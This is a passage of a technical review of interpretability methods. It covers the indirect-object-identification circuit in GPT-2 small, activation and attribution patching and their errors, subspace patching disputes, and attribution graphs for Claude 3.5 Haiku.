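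With the Name Movers' queries as the receiver, Wang and colleagues found that four heads in layers 7 and 8 affected the result. These heads attend mainly to the second "John", and patching them makes the Name Movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Wang and colleagues therefore called them S-Inhibition Heads, where S stands for the subject, John. The heads could steer attention away from John by passing on either the name ("avoid John") or its position ("avoid the second name in the list"). To distinguish these explanations, Wang and colleagues patched in the four heads' outputs from sentences in which the name signal, the position signal or both had changed. The table gives the resulting logit differences.

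| | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original name signal | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Signal about an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted name signal | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these figures with a mean error of 7 per cent of the normal logit difference:

$$\text{LD} \approx 2.31\, s_{\text{position}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{name}}$$

Each $s$ is 1 for an original signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $s_{\text{name}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the name signal. The label "avoid John" heads, based only on their attention, would have described the smaller part of what these heads do.

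The position signal comes from heads that detect the repeated "John". Some attend from the second "John" to the first. Others are induction heads, which attend to the word after the first "John" and depend on earlier heads that pass each token's identity to the next position. The full circuit has seven classes of heads.

| Class | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Pass a token's identity to the next position |
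| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the repetition by way of the word after the first "John" |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
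| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Copy a name when the Name Movers are missing |

The evidence for these names is uneven. The main Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads showed the expected attention patterns on repeated sequences of random tokens, well outside the original task, but Wang and colleagues say they ran out of time for some further checks. The Backup class is defined much more loosely. Removing all three Name Movers reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent. The class consists of the eight otherwise unclassified heads whose direct effect then exceeded 2 per cent, a cut-off Wang and colleagues call arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resemble Name Movers. Head 11.2 attends more to "John" than to "Mary" and mostly copies "John", which is the wrong name.

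### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues then tested the whole circuit on its own. They replaced the activations outside it with their averages over three-name sentences built from the same template. $F(C)$ is the mean logit difference of the circuit $C$, and $F(M)$ is that of the whole model $M$.

To be faithful, a circuit must have a logit difference, $F(C)$, close to the full model's, $F(M)$. The gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$ was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the logit difference.

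A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose that a model has two identical routes to the answer, either of which is enough. A circuit containing only one of them would be perfectly faithful. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when both lose the same heads. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

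should be small. In the example, removing the route that the circuit contains leaves the circuit with nothing, while the model carries on using the other route. A set of 26 heads has more than 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample. Random subsets and whole classes produced small gaps. A greedy search, which added whichever head widened the gap most, found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. The circuit fails this test, and since the offending sets mix heads from several classes, it's hard to say what is missing.

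Minimality requires that for each head there is some set $K$ such that removing the head as well as $K$ gives the circuit a different score from removing $K$ alone. For example, the score is 0.92 with the other three S-Inhibition Heads removed, and removing 7.9 too lowers it to 0.24. All 26 heads passed, but a small change was enough to pass. The weakest, 9.0 and 11.9, each changed the score by 0.04, about 1 per cent of the original, and only after Wang and colleagues had chosen a suitable $K$.

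A comparison with a simpler circuit shows why faithfulness isn't enough. Wang and colleagues built a naive version with 13 heads, leaving out the Backup and Negative Name Movers among others. Its gap from the full model was only 0.1, making it more faithful than the 26-head circuit. But the naive circuit and the model diverged when the researchers removed random sets of heads, or whole classes of heads, from both.

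Wang and colleagues measured all these figures with the MLP blocks intact. When they removed every MLP block except the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1. The 26 heads are the attention part of the mechanism, and what the MLP blocks contribute is still largely unknown.

If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, as the circuit suggests, then repeating the right name too should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives something away, the mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was only 0.4 per cent, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. Repetition clearly matters, as expected if a head singles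 out unrepeated names. But the model still ranked Mary higher in about three cases out of four, and the account of the circuit doesn't explain how.

### What changes with the corruption and the metric

Activation patching requires choosing how to corrupt the input and how to score the output. Zhang and Nanda tested how much the results of a single sweep over a model's components depend on these choices. They corrupted the input either by replacing a key token with a similar one, such as the second "John" with "Mary", or by adding Gaussian noise to the key token's embedding. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean over all heads.

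On the "Mary and John" task, the two methods detected different sets of heads. Every detected head belonged to the published circuit, but when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", every combination of method and metric missed at least two of the three Name Movers. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every combination found all three. Neither result is wrong, because the two experiments trace different information. The first changes which name is the answer, while the second changes which names are available to copy.

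Another problem with noise is that it creates inputs unlike any the model was trained on. On clean sentences, the Name Movers' attention weight on the right name was 0.58. Swapping tokens produced the same pattern with the names' roles exchanged, but adding noise split the attention between the names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads' values then brought the recovery score to 1.04 after a swap but only 0.49 after noise. The noise apparently damaged the mechanism as well as removing the information, and Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens wherever possible.

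The choice between adding noise and swapping tokens can affect a study's main conclusion. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak at the MLP blocks around layer 16, the pattern behind a well-known claim about where models store facts. With swapped tokens, the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out. On addition and subtraction problems in GPT-J, however, swapping gave the sharper peaks, by a factor of up to four.

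The choice of metric affects which heads patching can detect, because a probability cannot fall below zero. After a swap, the model gave the original correct name an average probability of 0.03. A head that suppresses this name can therefore lower its probability by at most 0.03, and the threshold for detection was a fall of 0.027. Negative Name Mover 11.10 scored −0.022 and went undetected. When the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names, the probability was already about 0.0005, and patching detected neither negative head. The logit difference has no such lower limit and revealed both. It also ignores any head that raises the logits of all names equally. This is useful for studying how the model chooses between Mary and John, but it can miss heads that help the model predict that a name comes next.

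Zhang and Nanda also found that restoring neighbouring MLP blocks together can have a larger effect than the sum of the effects of restoring them one by one. The peak effect was 1.40 times that sum for 3 blocks, 1.75 times for 5 and 1.59 times for 10.

### Interaction effects

A small formula shows where such discrepancies come from. Let two components $a$ and $b$ both equal 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and let

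$$\text{output} = a + b + k\,ab$$

The clean output is $2 + k$ and the corrupted output is 0. Restoring $a$ alone gives an output of 1. Corrupting $a$ alone lowers the output from $2 + k$ to 1, a drop of $1 + k$. The two measurements differ by $k$, the part of the output that depends on $a$ and $b$ being present together. If $k = 0$, the measurements agree. If $k = -1$, the formula is the OR from the earlier table, and corrupting $a$ alone doesn't change the output.

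Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the same thing happens in transformers. Here the part of $b$ falls to everything that reaches later layers without passing through the patched component, and there is always something of the kind, because the residual stream runs past every component. Let $Y_{ij}$ be the output when the component is clean ($i = 1$) or corrupted ($i = 0$) and the rest is clean ($j = 1$) or corrupted ($j = 0$). Denoising measures $Y_{10} - Y_{00}$, noising measures $Y_{11} - Y_{01}$, and the difference between them is the interaction:

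$$\text{INT} = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}$$

In the small formula, the interaction is $(2 + k) - 1 - 1 + 0 = k$. It is zero if the later layers respond linearly, and it tends to grow with the distance between the two inputs. For example, if corruption moved $a$ only from 1 to 0.5, the interaction would be $k/2$.

In GPT-2 small, the interactions are often larger than the effects researchers set out to measure. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched every head on 1,000 pairs of sentences, using three unrelated names in the corrupted sentence of each pair. The table shows the values for five heads in units of logit difference.

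| Head | Class | Gain from restoring it | Cost of corrupting it | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.58 | 0.29 | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.09 | −0.47 | −1.56 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.02 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.61 | −1.25 | 0.37 |

Head 9.9 ranks first of all 144 heads by one measure and twelfth by the other. The effect of head 9.6 changes sign: corrupting it improves the model's performance, so a researcher who relied on noising would classify this head, one of the three Name Movers, as harmful. Relying on denoising would make 5.5 and 8.6 seem irrelevant, because the corrupted sentence contains neither Mary nor John, and restoring the signal about which position to avoid therefore can't steer attention towards "Mary".

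The two measures agree more when the paired inputs are more similar. Their rank correlation across heads was 0.92 when the corruption only exchanged the names, compared with 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, unrelated names brought the correlation down to 0.15. But exchanging the names also hides part of the mechanism, because noising then leaves all four Induction Heads out of the top 26. Similar inputs reduce interactions partly because they hold constant some of what the circuit does.

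Measuring interactions between components also helps test the label "Backup Name Mover". If a head stands in for the Name Movers, corrupting it should do more harm once they are gone. For 10.2, the harm rises from 0.05 to 0.31, but for 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, three of the four heads that most resemble Name Movers, it changes by 0.02 at most. These results don't contradict those of Wang and colleagues, who selected the heads for their direct effect on the logits, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the full effect, including downstream reactions. But the results do suggest that "backup" describes some of the eight heads better than others.

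The same problem affects whole circuits. Corrupting the 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads contribute 1.44 when the circuit is intact. When the circuit is corrupted, they push towards the wrong name, and corrupting them too restores about 1.08 of the logit difference. Whether those heads help or harm the task therefore depends on the state of the circuit. The 1.44 is also the circuit's faithfulness gap in this experiment, about three times the 0.46 that Wang and colleagues obtained for the same heads when they replaced activations with averages.

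### Patching a single direction

So far the patches have replaced a component's whole activation. But if features are directions, a researcher who wants to name one needs to patch just that direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. Let $v$ be a vector of length 1, and let $h$ and $h'$ be the activations on the input under study and on the other input. The patched activation is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\, v$$

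Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can change the output as intended even though the model normally makes no use of the direction. Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that returns its input. It turns $x$ into the hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and computes

$$\text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

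Only $h_3$ carries the signal. The unit $h_1$ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The unit $h_2$ could affect the output but is dormant, because it is 0 on every input.

We now patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. Patching $h_3$ gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5, as it should. Patching along the diagonal between $h_1$ and $h_2$, with $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is again $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. This happens because the patch adds half of the difference in $h_1$ between the runs to $h_2$, which affects the output even though $h_1$ does not. From the output alone, we can't tell whether the network stores $x$ in $h_3$ or along the diagonal.

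Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search, which finds a direction by gradient descent, to search for a direction that represents which of the two names comes first. They searched in the MLP block of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little. This block has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation do not affect its output. For comparison, they also searched in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured success as the percentage by which a patch reduced the logit difference. A value above 100 meant that the patched model preferred the wrong name on average.

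| What they patched | MLP block, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the MLP direction, removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect. Replacing the block's entire activation, which transfers all of the block's information about the order of the names, made the model slightly more confident in the right answer. In the residual stream, where the connected part is the part that the three Name Movers' queries can read, the three patches had similar effects. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP block's weights with random ones, which can hardly contain a learned representation of name order.

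Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations on real inputs naturally vary in directions that have no effect on later layers, so even a good representation will usually have a disconnected part. Their example is $h_3$ in the three-unit network. The output is $2h_2 + h_3$, so changes along $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$ don't affect it. Subtracting this vector from $h_3$'s direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, leaves a connected part of $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with that part moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the intended change, so $h_3$ would fail the test even though it is the one direction that everyone agrees is genuine.

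That figure depends on using the connected part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues first stretch it to length 1 and patch along that direction, which does bring the output to 5. Wu and colleagues expect the stretching to make the loss worse, but in this network it removes the loss. However, the diagonal direction now passes the test too. The output depends on a single direction in the hidden layer, so every connected part points along it, and the test cannot separate genuine directions from dormant ones. The three-unit network is therefore weak evidence of how the test performs in GPT-2, where the MLP block has 768 outputs.

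Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. The patch along the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they take as a failure to find anything. They point out that a patch can remove a large percentage of the logit difference without changing the model's behaviour. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component matters if patching it removes nearly half of the logit difference, even if that patch alone rarely changes the answer. The criticism of a second experiment is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues had made GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by patching a direction fitted to a single pair of facts, and they tested it on the same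 pair, so the direction may only force one particular answer.

The two groups agree on the central facts. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the best direction in the residual stream after layer 8 changed the answer as intended in about 70 per cent of cases, while the best direction in the MLP block did so in 4 per cent. They too conclude that the block carries hardly any information about the order of the names. Patching along the MLP direction shifts the output, but on both groups' evidence the model does not rely on that direction to keep track of name order. The groups still disagree about how to describe the discovery. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as evidence of latent causal structure. Makelov and colleagues concede that a block could contain two representations that normally cancel out, but find this implausible because almost every MLP block between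 two communicating heads would have to contain such a pair.

The label "name position" is much better justified for the learned direction in the residual stream, and the size of its effect is only one reason. Makelov and colleagues computed the direction that most strongly shifts the Name Movers' attention between the two names. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction was 0.78, against about 0.03 for random vectors. They also confirmed that the S-Inhibition Heads write to the learned direction. These findings provide evidence, separate from the patch itself, of which components produce the signal and which read it.

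It is less clear that the label fits any single head. Wu and colleagues traced the signal mainly to the attention heads of layer 8, but when they searched each head's output separately, no patch changed the model's answer. Patching the layer's two S-Inhibition Heads, 8.6 and 8.10, together changed the answer in less than 20 per cent of cases. This measure counts only changed answers, so it would miss a head that supplies part of the signal, and the result is compatible with several heads each doing so.

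## Estimating effects from gradients: attribution methods

Exact activation patching requires one run per component and prompt, so patching all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 prompts takes 102,400 runs. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects at once from gradients, the slopes of the output with respect to each activation. These estimates can be badly wrong, and researchers have proposed several corrections.

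### A first-order estimate

Let $M(a)$ be the output metric, such as the logit difference, as a function of one component's activation $a$. A patch changes the activation by $\delta$. Taylor's theorem splits the new output into

$$M(a+\delta) = M(a) + \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{T}H\delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

The gradient $\nabla M$ lists how fast the output changes with each number in $a$. The matrix $H$ of second derivatives describes how the gradient itself changes, and $\Phi$ collects the higher-order terms. Exact patching measures $\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a)$, while attribution patching keeps only the first-order term:

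$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$$

Running the model once on each of the two inputs gives $\delta$ for every component. One backward pass, the procedure that also computes gradients in training, gives every gradient. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, scored all 32,491 connections between the components of GPT-2 small on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds. Patching each connection separately would have taken more than three million runs.

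The estimate fails when the slope changes between the two activations. Suppose the output is a sigmoid, $M(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and a patch moves $z$ from 6 to 0. The output falls from 0.998 to 0.5, a drop of about 0.498. But the curve is nearly flat at 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a drop of only $6 \times 0.0025 \approx 0.015$. Adding the second-order term raises this to 0.059, which is still far too low. Using the slope at 0 instead, which is 0.25, gives an estimate of 1.5, which is far too high.

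An attention head that can attend to only two positions behaves this way. Its attention weight on one position is a sigmoid of the difference between the two positions' scores, so the patch moves the head from attending almost entirely to one position to attending equally to both.

Integrated gradients repairs the estimate by averaging the slope along the whole path. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

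$$\Delta = \int_0^1 \nabla M(a + t\delta)\cdot\delta \; dt$$

holds exactly, so the only error comes from using finitely many points. In the example, the slopes at 5, 3 and 1 are 0.007, 0.045 and 0.197. Their average is 0.083, which gives a drop of 0.497.

| Method | Points used | Estimated drop |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 6 | 0.015 |
| One second-order step | 6 | 0.059 |
| Three second-order steps | 6, 4, 2 | 0.449 |
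| Integrated gradients, ends of steps | 4, 2, 0 | 0.745 |
| Integrated gradients, midpoints | 5, 3, 1 | 0.497 |
| True value | | 0.498 |

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, found a similar failure in trained models. McCann replaced each of the six layers of Pythia-70m with its mean activation and compared the resulting change in loss with the two estimates. The correlation was 0.05 for attribution patching and 0.98 for integrated gradients with 32 points. McCann's explanation is that training ends near a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is small and mostly noise. Effects on the loss may therefore be especially hard to estimate from gradients, since training does not push the slope of a logit difference towards zero in the same way.

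McCann also warns against reading much into the high correlation. Integrated gradients equals the measured effect by a mathematical identity, so the match confirms the arithmetic without showing that anyone has understood the layers.

### EAP-IG, AtP* and relevance patching

Integrated gradients loses most of the speed advantage when it is applied to one component at a time. With 10 points per head, Llama-3.1-8B requires 10,240 backward passes per prompt, which Zhang and Wang estimate would take about 25 GPU-days per task. Methods that use less compute target particular sources of error.

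Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores connections instead of components. It multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input, so it has the same problem with flat slopes. EAP-IG addresses this by averaging the gradients over several points between the two inputs. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) computes these gradients at the midpoint of each step, while the original implementation computes them at the end of each step. With $T$ steps, using midpoints makes the error shrink in proportion to $1/T^2$ instead of $1/T$.

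EAP-IG keeps compute low by moving the whole input at once, but this changes what it measures. Suppose the output is $ab$, an AND gate whose inputs are both 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run. Restoring $a$ alone in the corrupted run has no effect, while corrupting $a$ alone in the clean run has the full effect. Along the joint path, where $a = b = t$, the slope with respect to $a$ is $t$, which averages ½. EAP-IG therefore gives each component half the credit, which is a reasonable way to divide the total but does not equal the effect of any single patch.

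Kramár and colleagues introduced AtP* in 2024 to address two errors that make important components look unimportant. The first is saturated attention, which *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) also discusses. An attention weight $\alpha$ close to zero becomes large only once its score has risen by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, or 4.6 for a weight of 0.01. AtP* therefore changes how the estimate handles attention scores. The second is cancellation, where a component's positive and negative effects on the output nearly balance in the gradient, although the true effects may not balance. AtP* leaves out parts of the gradient to expose such components.

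Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the gradient with a signal that passes credit backwards under a conservation rule, and it needs only one backward pass. If the credit on a layer's outputs totals 0.5, the credit on its inputs must also sum to 0.5. Credit therefore doesn't vanish where the function is flat, but the resulting score may not equal the effect of a patch.

Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG and RelP select quite different circuits for the same task. The two methods' rankings of components on the same example had a mean correlation of only 0.36. EAP-IG drew more of its components from early layers than RelP did, and in the two Gemma 2 models, more than 93 per cent of the components in its circuits were MLP blocks. A researcher who uses only one method can't tell how much of such a pattern is due to the method rather than the model.

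### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang compared the estimates with exact patching in models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1), with between 124 million and 9 billion parameters. Their tasks were the "Mary and John" sentences, factual prompts, and sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1742 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a number above 42. The metric was the log-probability of the right token. From the Taylor expansion, the error of attribution patching is

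$$E = \Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{T}H\delta + \Phi(\delta), \qquad |\Phi(\delta)| \le \tfrac{1}{6}L\lVert\delta\rVert^3$$

where $L$ limits how fast $H$ changes along the path. Their correction adds the first error term to the estimate. This requires only the product $H\delta$, not the whole matrix, and costs about three times as much as attribution patching. For large patches they split $\delta$ into $K$ steps and correct each one, which reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of $K^2$.

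The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
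| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |

The correction works very well for names in GPT-2 small and Llama. In Pythia-410M, a single step overshoots and makes the estimate worse, and five steps only partly help. On the factual prompts, five-step correction and integrated gradients have nearly the same large error, although both should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. Increasing the number of points from 10 to 35 also did not reduce the error of integrated gradients for names in Pythia-410M. These results suggest that much of the remaining error comes from something other than too few steps, perhaps a mismatch between what the gradients and the exact patches measure. If so, the figures for facts overstate the error of the first-order approximation.

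Zhang and Wang conclude that the error comes mainly from the downstream network's response to the patch, not from the patched component's own nonlinearity. For a neuron with input $z$ and activation function $f$, they tried the local correction $\tfrac{1}{2}f''(z)\delta^2$. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). The local correction produced errors above 750 per cent, which was worse than no correction.

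For attention heads the conclusion is almost automatic, because they patched each head's output and everything after that is downstream. The evidence about neurons is weaker. If the rest of the network turns the neuron's output into $g(f(z))$, then

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = g''(f(z))\,f'(z)^2 + g'(f(z))\,f''(z)$$

The neuron's own curvature $f''$ matters in proportion to $g'$, which measures how strongly the output depends on that neuron. The local correction omits $g'$, which varies between neurons and can be negative, so the lack of correlation isn't surprising. In Pythia-410M, patching neurons before the activation function gave a median error of 35.2 per cent, compared with 4.3 per cent when patching after it. The neuron's own activation function therefore seems to cause much of the error.

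The correction also provides a warning sign. Zhang and Wang's reliability score compares the second-order term with the estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{T}H\delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|}$$

In the sigmoid example, the ratio is $0.044/0.015 \approx 3$, ten times the suggested threshold of 0.3. It still understates the error, which is about 33 times the estimate. In Pythia-410M, the threshold flagged 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were that far off. Out of 1,000 estimates, a researcher would recheck about 400, find 144 that were off by more than half, and miss about 18 others.

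An error in attribution patching can leave an important head out of a circuit. On the "Mary and John" task, exact patching gave head 4.11 of GPT-2 small an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of the model's 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, so a circuit of the top 26 heads would have excluded it. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th. The estimated top 26 included the other 25 heads in the true top 26, so attribution patching was a good first filter here.

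Zhang and Wang call head 4.11 a duplicate-token head, but Wang and colleagues classified it as a Previous Token Head, which better fits the diagonal attention pattern that Zhang and Wang report. Zhang and Wang also swap the labels of 9.9, a Name Mover, and 10.7, a Negative Name Mover. These errors don't change the measured effects, but a reader who relied on the labels would misunderstand what the heads do.

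Researchers often patch only the components with the largest estimates exactly and accept the other estimates unchecked, which would miss a head like 4.11. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) also measure a sample of components with smaller estimates. They add the sample's median error to every unchecked estimate, because most errors on a single prompt tend to have the same sign. In Gemma-2-9B, this made the average error 17 to 26 per cent lower than spending the same computing time on checking the largest estimates. Errors also recur from prompt to prompt. On factual prompts, corrections learned from earlier prompts removed 75 to 79 per cent of the error in components' average effects.

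The first-order estimate is much more accurate for small patches, because the leading error term grows with the square of $\delta$. When Zhang and Wang patched single latents of sparse autoencoders in GPT-2 small, the correlation between the estimated and exact effects was at least 0.9996.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a map of how latents influence one another and the output on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build these graphs from a more interpretable replacement for part of the model. They train a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the MLP blocks by means of sparse latents. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation from itself, whereas a transcoder predicts a block's output from its input. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

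$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the latents that read at layer $\ell'$, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$.

They trained transcoders with up to 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the largest transcoder replaced the 18-layer model's MLP blocks, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50 per cent of test prompts. They chose prompts that the original model completed correctly but without assigning the answer a very high probability.

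To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make the replacement agree exactly with the original. They add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the true one, and they fix the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors at their original values. Direct influences between latents are then linear. If latent $s$ has activation $a_s$ and connects to latent $t$ with weight $w_{s\to t}$, the edge between them is

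$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

and the input to $t$ is the sum of its incoming edges. A source with activation 3 and weight 0.5, for example, contributes 1.5. No Taylor error arises within this replacement, but the replacement may compute the answer in a different way from the model, even though their outputs match.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also doesn't explain why the model attended to one part of the prompt over another. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B" to a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer only as far as latents on the correct option. Traces also stop at error nodes, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. When a request for malware had scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused.

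A full graph can have millions of edges. To prune it, they take absolute values, scale each node's incoming edges to sum to 1, and add up the strengths of all paths from each node to the output:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then prune the edges in a similar way. This typically removes nine nodes in ten. In one graph for an acronym, the default left 55 nodes, and raising the threshold to 95 per cent left 236. They call the thresholds arbitrary and chose them to keep the graphs readable.

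### Grouping and naming the latents

People then name the latents by looking at the text that activates each one, the tokens it promotes and its connections in the graph. They group latents with similar roles into "supernodes". For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three latents respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Ameisen and colleagues group them because all three help the model write a "D".

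The researchers use their own judgement to choose the pruning threshold, the labels, the groups and the part of the graph to display. They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. Their criterion for grouping depends on the claim they want to make about the mechanism. One group related to Michael Jordan includes a latent that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. They do not measure how much of the behaviour the simplified diagrams explain, partly because the diagrams deliberately omit nodes that are necessary but uninteresting.

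Ameisen and colleagues plotted each latent's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and found that they had made numerous mistakes when labelling addition latents from text alone. For example, they had labelled one latent as responding to sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Both descriptions fit many of the same examples, but only the mistaken one predicts activity on 32 + 43. Labels for a concept like refusal can't be checked this way, because there is no complete table of inputs.

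### What the validation covers

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph contains a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" and a more direct one. The researchers chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group but left the "say a capital" group almost unchanged. When they replaced the "Texas" group with a "California" group from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". A direct association between Dallas and Austin could not by itself produce this result.

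Some agreement between graphs and interventions is guaranteed. The intervention fixes MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer must match the graph. Effects on later latents can differ from the graph, and Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence. Researchers also choose how strongly to intervene. Setting a group of latents to zero often changes too little, so Lindsey and colleagues push it to a negative multiple of its normal value. In the companion experiments, Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect.

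Detailed predictions can fail even when the general pattern holds. On 36 + 59, suppressing the latents for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the 18-layer model more broadly. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second of ablating the first. When they perturbed the replacement model and the original in the same way, the resulting changes in activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so short paths have better support than long ones.

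The published examples are also selected. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the successes as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as a representative sample.

### Reproducing a graph

Work on the reproducibility of these methods is still scattered, and much of it concerns related circuits instead of complete attribution graphs. *CircuitSteer* (2026) built circuits of sparse-autoencoder latents in Gemma-2-2B twice, each time drawing new examples from the same pool. Of all the edges found in either circuit, 77% appeared in both for toxic text and 58% for sycophancy. At 58%, two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 73. The steering directions computed from the circuits were much more stable, with cosine similarities of 0.90 for toxic text and 0.97 for sycophancy, because averaging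 over many latents hides changes in individual edges. These figures are rough because they come from only two draws.

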